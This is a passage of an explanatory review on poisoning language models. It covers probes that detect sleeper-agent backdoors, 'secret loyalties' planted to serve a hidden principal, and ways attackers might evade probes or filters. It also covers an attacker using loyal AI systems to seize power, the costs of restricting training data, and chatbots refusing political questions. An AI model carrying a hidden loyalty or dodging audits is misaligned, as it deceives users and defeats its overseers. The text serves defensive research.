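According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, MacDiarmid and colleagues used such probes in 2024 on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They set the *u* values using examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the probes still identified prompts that would set off the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* puts their reported AUROC, a measure of accuracy, above 99 per cent. This means that a probe would score a randomly chosen triggering prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time.

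A probe doesn't solve the sampling problem, because it can detect a trigger only when a prompt contains it. If auditors ran the probe on 10,000 random prompts, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million. The probe is more useful as an alarm on a live chatbot, where the trigger will eventually appear, but false alarms are a problem. If the alarm caught 99 per cent of triggering prompts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger. An operator could reduce false alarms by making the probe less sensitive, but it might then miss more real triggers.

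It is also unclear how well the result carries over to other models. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that a different family of models might not show the same internal signs, and that an attacker who knew about a probe could train a backdoor to avoid it. Some probes need information that auditors are unlikely to have. Researchers trained the probes in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) on examples labelled as clean or triggered, which required already knowing the trigger.

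Researchers who can detect a trigger can't necessarily control what it does. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examined models with a harmless backdoor that switched them from English to French or German, and broke down their activations into features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not always control the switch. The researchers could suppress the switch by disabling other features.

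Qin, Hua and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, assuming that an auditor already knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find what triggered it, such as a mention of a particular year. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### When there is no fixed trigger

An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor decides in advance on both the cue and the response, whereas one who plants a secret loyalty makes the model advance somebody's interests and may leave the timing and method to the model. Banerjee describes loyalties by how many situations bring them out and how freely the model chooses its actions. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted appeared in a narrow range of situations, but it still depended on the meaning of the conversation rather than a set phrase.

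A Karsel chatbot that was secretly loyal to the upstream government might play down the maintenance failures in a minister's briefing, steer an investor towards a friendly engineering firm, and give the student a balanced answer. Such a chatbot would lack most of the signs that Microsoft's scanner looks for. No single phrase sets off all these actions, so the model may have no recurring trigger to leak. The cue is the meaning of the whole prompt, so there is no separate group of trigger tokens with an odd attention pattern. The responses also vary, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had already found that uncertainty dropped less for insecure code than for a fixed sentence. Their study did not cover triggers that depend on context.

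*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor of this kind, which responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. They used one setting instead of the scanner's 510, so they didn't test the full method, but the result suggests that the first step would often find nothing useful.

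Probes may work better because they don't need a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods and encourage others to try probes on their models. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests checking whether a model's activations represent one candidate principal as an authority in a way that they don't represent others. Auditors would have to choose the comparisons carefully, since a model will represent a president differently from a mayor even if it has no secret loyalty to either.

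Secret loyalties seem harder to plant than simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger gave a model a simple fixed-trigger backdoor for comparison, and it worked every time after about 900 training examples. The secret loyalty needed about 60,000 examples to work 70 per cent of the time. An attacker who needs that much data leaves more of it for somebody to find.

### Tracing behaviour back to documents

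Lamerton and Roger had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random samples from each of several training datasets and rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Samples rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A developer could easily check a few flagged samples by hand, so this worked much better than questioning the finished models. But the poison was common, and a sample this small would almost certainly miss rare poison. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers might use subliminal learning to evade such checks.

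Reading all the training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text from a training set of 100 trillion tokens. To get the equivalent of 250 documents past it, an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, only 0.0003 per cent of the total. Their calculation assumes that the filter never deletes good text. If it wrongly removed 1 per cent of the good text, the developer would lose about a trillion tokens.

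The search becomes easier once somebody has noticed a suspicious behaviour. If the chatbot keeps blaming saboteurs, the developer can start by searching the training data for that claim. A more general method, called data attribution, estimates how much each document contributed to an answer. Retraining the model without a document and comparing the answers would measure its contribution exactly, but doing this for billions of documents would take far too much computation. During training, each document shifts the model's weights slightly in some direction. Many methods instead calculate which direction would make the suspicious answer more likely, then rank the documents by how closely their shifts match it.

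The developer could then remove the top-ranked documents, train a smaller model on the rest and see whether it still blames saboteurs. The ranking could also help show where a slant came from. A few hundred near-identical pages from unknown sites would suggest that someone planted them, while thousands of ordinary newspaper articles would suggest that the model inherited the slant.

Banerjee and Aarne list searching a finished model for hidden manipulation as an open problem. They consider it more manageable than filtering for every possible poison, because there may be few behaviours bad enough to worry about. But the search can fail even when defenders know what they are looking for. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Phantom Transfer*, in which poisoned data got past a filter that had been given the attack's exact target.

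Banerjee and Aarne also recommend testing the copies of a model that developers save during training. If a behaviour is missing from one copy and present in the next, the developer can start by checking the data used in training between the two. This should work best for poison concentrated in one stage, such as a batch of fine-tuning examples from a single supplier. Poison scattered through pretraining would probably take effect too gradually to show a clear change between copies.

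One encouraging precedent is a 2025 exercise in which Marks and colleagues had teams of auditors examine a model with a hidden objective. According to *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the successful auditors identified the objective after finding the training data that had implanted it.

### How serious the threat is

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers have neglected secret loyalties and should give the problem priority. Customers and regulators can object if a developer openly tells its model to favour somebody, but a secret loyalty is designed to escape their notice. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research group calls a rough note, considers the extreme case of an attacker using secretly loyal AI systems to seize power.

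Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years. The main reason is that AI systems may soon be able to develop their successors without human help, and a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to them. Banerjee worries most about states and the leaders of AI companies, who have access and motive.

Banerjee and Aarne regard a general political slant as the least worrying form of manipulation because standard tests can detect it fairly easily. That ranking makes sense if the worry is coups and sabotage. But for a student asking about Karsel, a slant is a much more likely problem, and neutrality audits disagree with each other, which suggests that slant is harder to measure than Banerjee and Aarne imply.

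Defenders also have some advantages. Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty is easier to guard against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals by accident. An attacker has to tamper with something, which can leave traces in logs and data, and a company can dismiss an attacker it catches. Models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they can check one another's work. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that a loyal model may need a way to recognise its principal, which would let auditors pose as that person and watch what the model does.

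The same essay points out that an attacker, unlike an accident of training, can study known audits and adjust a model until it passes them. Checking models against one another works only while several companies have comparable models, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead.

The experiments partly support both views. Lamerton and Roger showed that a planted loyalty can pass black-box tests, but theirs was also unreliable. Even when Petri was given the politician's identity and the conditions, it rarely or never set off the loyalty in the three models with more diluted training data. A loyalty that seldom appears is hard to detect but also of little use to the attacker. Lamerton and Roger think someone with better data and more resources could make a more reliable one.

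Most of these writers agree the threat is serious and manageable, so they differ mainly over how much of the defence will be ready in time. Banerjee is not confident that the leading companies currently have the monitoring, logging and security that the defenders' advantages depend on.

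## What is lost when learning is restricted

Testers can't reliably find hidden manipulation in a finished model, so a developer might prefer to limit what the model learns. That means deciding what the model may learn from and when. The table lists five policies, from strictest to loosest.

| Policy | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sources only | Most text from strangers, including planted comments and copied propaganda | Everyday knowledge, small publishers, and views the approver overlooks |
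| Filtered web | Spam, known propaganda sites and chosen subjects | Honest pages that resemble bad ones |
| Frozen weights with live search | Lasting changes to the model after release | Reliable answers when a search finds only bad pages |
| Regular retraining | Outdated knowledge and, if the developer has cleaned the data, old poison | A stable model that auditors can study for long, since each run may add new poison |
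| Continuous learning from users | Outdated knowledge and mistakes that users notice | Time to check what the model has learned before it affects other people |

Most commercial chatbots combine the middle three. Retraining carries a risk that is easy to miss, because the web changes between training runs. For example, a model retrained on a newer Common Crawl archive could learn from far more Pravda pages.

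### Learning from users since Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of a system that learned from users with few limits. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and it adapted to what people wrote to it. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Two days after the release, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for Tay's "offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Lee said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked. Some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, so it is hard to say how much of the abuse it had learned.

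With today's chatbots, one user's words are less likely to affect another user's answers. What someone types normally affects only that conversation. Many chatbots also have a memory, which saves notes about a user and adds them to the model's input in that user's later conversations. Saving notes doesn't change the model's weights, so if a student gets the chatbot to accept that saboteurs destroyed the Karsel dam, its answers change only for that student's account. Memory does make some attacks last longer. If a hostile web page gets the chatbot to save a false note, that note can influence the user's conversations for months.

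When learning is restricted, one user's feedback takes longer to affect the answers other people get. Developers collect ratings and some conversations, choose what to use, train a new version and test it before release. This gives them a chance to catch a coordinated campaign, but ratings can distort a model without any attacker, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

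The delay also means that a system can repeat an error after a user corrects it. If an engineer who worked on the Karsel dam corrected a wrong date in an answer, the next person to ask would get the wrong date again. The correction can help others only if the developer selects it for a later training run.

### What a guarantee costs

None of the five policies tells a developer how much planted text a model can withstand. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) gives an exact answer for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The method has three steps:

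1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves the others.
2. The developer trains *k* models, one on each part.
3. The models vote on each new input. If two categories tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 articles about dam failures, each labelled with a cause. The developer splits them into 250 parts of about 200 articles and trains one model on each part. Given a report on Karsel, 160 models vote for neglect and 90 for sabotage, a lead of 70. An attacker who adds one article changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from neglect to sabotage and cuts the lead by two.

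| Poisoned articles added | Votes for neglect, at worst | Votes for sabotage, at worst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 90 | Neglect |
| 34 | 126 | 124 | Neglect |
| 35 | 125 | 125 | Neglect, if it comes first in the list |
| 36 | 124 | 126 | Sabotage |

In general, with two categories, the result is safe against

⌊(*a* − *b* − *t*) / 2⌋

added or deleted examples, where *a* is the winner's votes and *b* the runner-up's. The value of *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. A lead of 70 therefore guarantees the result against 35 poisoned examples, or 34 if ties go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

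The drawback is that each model learns from only 1/*k* of the data. A lead in votes can't exceed *k*, so the guarantee can't exceed *k*/2, and stronger protection requires more models with less data each. On handwritten digits, an easy task, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the results for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted examples. That requires more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 60 of the 60,000 training images on average. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the guarantee for half the images covered only nine examples. On German traffic signs, it covered 20.

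The guarantee also applies to honest articles, so a small number of them can't correct the system. If an inquiry found that saboteurs really had destroyed the Karsel dam, and the developer added 30 articles about its findings to the training set, this vote could not change. If most of the original 50,000 articles were slanted, the method would protect the slant.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs *n* clean examples to learn something, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If so, no other method can improve on the partition method's protection by more than a constant factor, provided the models in the partition method learn from as few examples as possible.

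For language models, the loss in capability and the added computation would be far too great. To guarantee anything against the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, a developer would need about 500 models that all gave the same answer. Splitting Olmo 3's 6 trillion training tokens among them would leave 12 billion each. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, so that would be enough for a model of 600 million parameters, roughly a fiftieth of the size of the larger Olmo 3. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to answer a single question. To withstand the roughly 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, the developer would need about 80,000 models, each trained on the equivalent of some 600 novels.

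The method is also hard to apply to chatbots, because their answers aren't categories. Five hundred models might agree that neglect caused the disaster but write 500 different sentences, so there would be no matching answers to count as votes. They could vote on each token instead, but the guarantee would then have to hold at every token, since one changed word can alter everything after it. Training would also have to give exactly the same result each time, which is difficult across thousands of processors. The method seems better suited to the small classifiers that filter training data, because they sort documents into categories.

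### Removing one subject

Much less is lost when only a single subject is removed from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. A more careful version sent those documents to a second classifier, and running it took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

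The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two main tests of the removed knowledge. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities on questions covering 53 academic subjects and on tests of common sense and reading. But they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. In the last stage of pretraining, the second classifier approved nearly half of the documents that the strict filter had dropped, so the strict filter probably discarded a lot of harmless science.

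The filtered models resisted relearning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about it, far more than safeguards added after pretraining usually withstand. This fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors. An attacker could train for longer but would need more good data on the subject, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be the main obstacle. The dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to create.

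However, search can undo the protection. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. A company that keeps its weights private might benefit from this by letting only trusted users search a database on the subject.

The method works better for facts than for attitudes. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models that had seen it, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may have to learn what bad behaviour looks like to avoid it, whereas precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove. By that reasoning, removing every article about Karsel would leave a chatbot ignorant of the disaster, but removing state newspapers might not make it less inclined to trust governments. The chatbot might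 even become worse at recognising propaganda, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried something similar with a much larger model. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. To limit misuse of the weights, it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent. The released model therefore failed twice as many tasks, but it still did far better than the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3 per cent.

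The cuts had a limited effect partly because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material scattered through its general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and it removed both while keeping general coding tasks. Moonshot also built the model by further training K3, so it couldn't remove what K3 had learned in its original pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start.

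K3.1 Pro is still strong at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. But the comparison with the unrestricted version covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how the cuts affected ordinary programming. The cuts also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to find the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

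### Models that learn only from approved text

Developers who train only on approved text usually do so to respect copyright rather than to prevent manipulation, but their results still give some idea of what is lost under such a rule.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two 7-billion-parameter models. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It did well on academic knowledge and programming but worse on everyday common sense, possibly because the collection contains few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports.

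The supply of such text is also limited. To train the second model on 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

An open licence also doesn't make text safe. The Common Pile includes forum answers, GitHub comments and wikis, all of which strangers can write. People also attach open licences to work they don't own, and Kandpal and colleagues left out several large sources because they couldn't trust the licence information.

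A looser rule is to use the web but leave out sites that ask AI crawlers to stay away. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied the requests in force in January 2025 to an existing dataset, which removed 8 per cent of its tokens. They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each:

| Training data | Average score on ten general benchmarks |
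|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers | 42.8% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

These differences are too small to matter. Fan and colleagues think removing the news publishers changed so little because other sites republish the news. Such copying helps developers who have lost access to newspapers, but it also lets propaganda get past a blocklist.

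The model trained without the blocked sites was also worse at rejecting claims altered to deceive language models, and the team suggests that newspaper articles help with this. A rule that protects publishers could therefore make a model easier to fool. In a separate experiment, leaving out major medical publishers weakened the model's medical knowledge.

The strictest limits on training data have produced the weakest results so far. GPT-NL, a Dutch model from the research organisation TNO and its partners, is trained only on text used with permission, and not on web crawls or Wikipedia. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) reports that the model's factual knowledge in Dutch was barely better than guessing. Apertus-8B, a smaller Swiss model trained on web text that excludes sites that have opted out, beat it on all four Dutch tests.

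This was not a controlled comparison, because the two models differ in other ways. The GPT-NL figures are also provisional, and Open Future is campaigning for a levy on AI companies as an alternative to licensing. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports a more positive view from GPT-NL's research manager, who says the model summarises text better than older models such as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

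Developers can stretch a small approved collection by having other models rewrite it. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes a dataset of nearly 80 billion tokens generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model of about 600 million parameters trained on it came within 4.7 percentage points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests, but lagged well behind on those that depend on broad knowledge of the web.

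The developer approved the Wikipedia articles, but the models that expanded them had learned from a leading commercial model whose training data outsiders can't inspect. If the commercial model had a slant or a hidden trait, some of it might have passed into the new dataset. A developer who wants to use only approved sources would also have to approve the models that write the data.

Restricting training data can cause only a small loss of accuracy in narrow tasks. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares fine-tuning on 2,657 articles with fine-tuning on only the 1,431 that had permissive licences. The restricted version was 1.2 percentage points less accurate. Some of that loss may come from having about half as much data.

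### Who bears the cost

Most languages have much less training data to lose than English does. English usually makes up nearly half of a month's Common Crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so a filter that removed a tenth of the English text would still leave a great deal. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about a fortieth of the Olmo 3 mix, and German is one of the better-supplied languages. The GPT-NL project had fewer than 55 billion Dutch tokens and chose not to use a web-crawled dataset with more than 150 billion.

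Deciding whether to exclude state-coordinated text is hardest where a government controls most of the press. A developer who removed every document containing such text from a Chinese dataset would still have plenty of Chinese text left. In Turkmen, the same filter might remove most of the available writing about the country's politics. The chatbot's answers about Turkmenistan would then be less informed, or would rely on what foreigners had written in English and Russian. The filter might also remove useful information, such as the local vaccine schedule. A developer could keep the state's articles and label their publisher in the training data, but Waight and colleagues didn't test whether that reduces the slant in a chatbot's answers.

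Restrictions also make a model slower to learn about new events. A model's built-in knowledge ends with its training data, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, and an approved list adds a further delay. On the morning after the Karsel dam fails, no reference work describes the disaster, and the only sources are local reporters, witnesses and two governments already blaming each other. A chatbot restricted to approved sources would describe the dam as still standing. One with live search would find reports of the flood, but reliable pages would be scarcest at that point. Fan and colleagues' finding that news publishers hardly matter doesn't settle this, because their tests relied largely on facts that other sites had also covered.

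Filters and approved lists favour people who publish through recognised institutions, which puts minority views at a disadvantage. No approved list would include an engineer's personal blog post about cracks in the dam wall, though it might be the most honest account available. Models already do worse in English dialects that are rare online, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Stricter filters could widen that gap if they wrongly classify unfamiliar writing as bad.

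Licensing has a similar effect. GPT-NL has the archives of more than 30 national and regional news titles, which TNO expected to double its supply of high-quality Dutch (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025). But Open Future points out that only large, organised publishers can negotiate such deals, while individual writers realistically cannot. A model built on licensed news would therefore learn Dutch politics mostly as the main newspapers report it, which may be better than learning it from anonymous websites but isn't neutral.

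### Refusing political questions

A developer can also restrict a model's answers instead of its training data. Before the 2024 elections, Google had Gemini decline many election questions and refer people to its search engine. The company described this as caution on an important topic.

Refusal has some advantages, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue has praised Gemini for declining loaded questions. A chatbot that declines to discuss Karsel can't repeat a planted story about it, whether the story came from training data, a web search or a doctored system prompt. A voter who misses an election because a chatbot gave the wrong date can't vote afterwards. A slight bias in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could reach more people than any newspaper.

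But refusal also withholds facts and favours the stronger side, as Fisher and colleagues argue, and it harms some people more than others. Voters have plenty of other sources on presidential candidates but may have very few on local judges. People whose government censors the press may have no good alternative.

The developer also has to decide which questions are political. Vaccination, climate change and the history of a border are matters of both fact and political dispute, and a broad rule would cover all three. Even a rule that sounds equal can work unequally, as the one-sided rejections in the *Poli-Bias* tests showed.

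Refusals also make slant harder to audit. Someone who gets no answer may still turn to a less careful chatbot, or to the search results the first chatbot would have read.

Under a narrower rule, the chatbot would give the facts but withhold its verdict. It could describe both governments' accounts of the Karsel dam's destruction and the maintenance records without saying who was responsible, just as it could explain two candidates' policies without choosing between them. This avoids most of the critics' objections, but an interested party may have written the sources the chatbot relies on for those facts.
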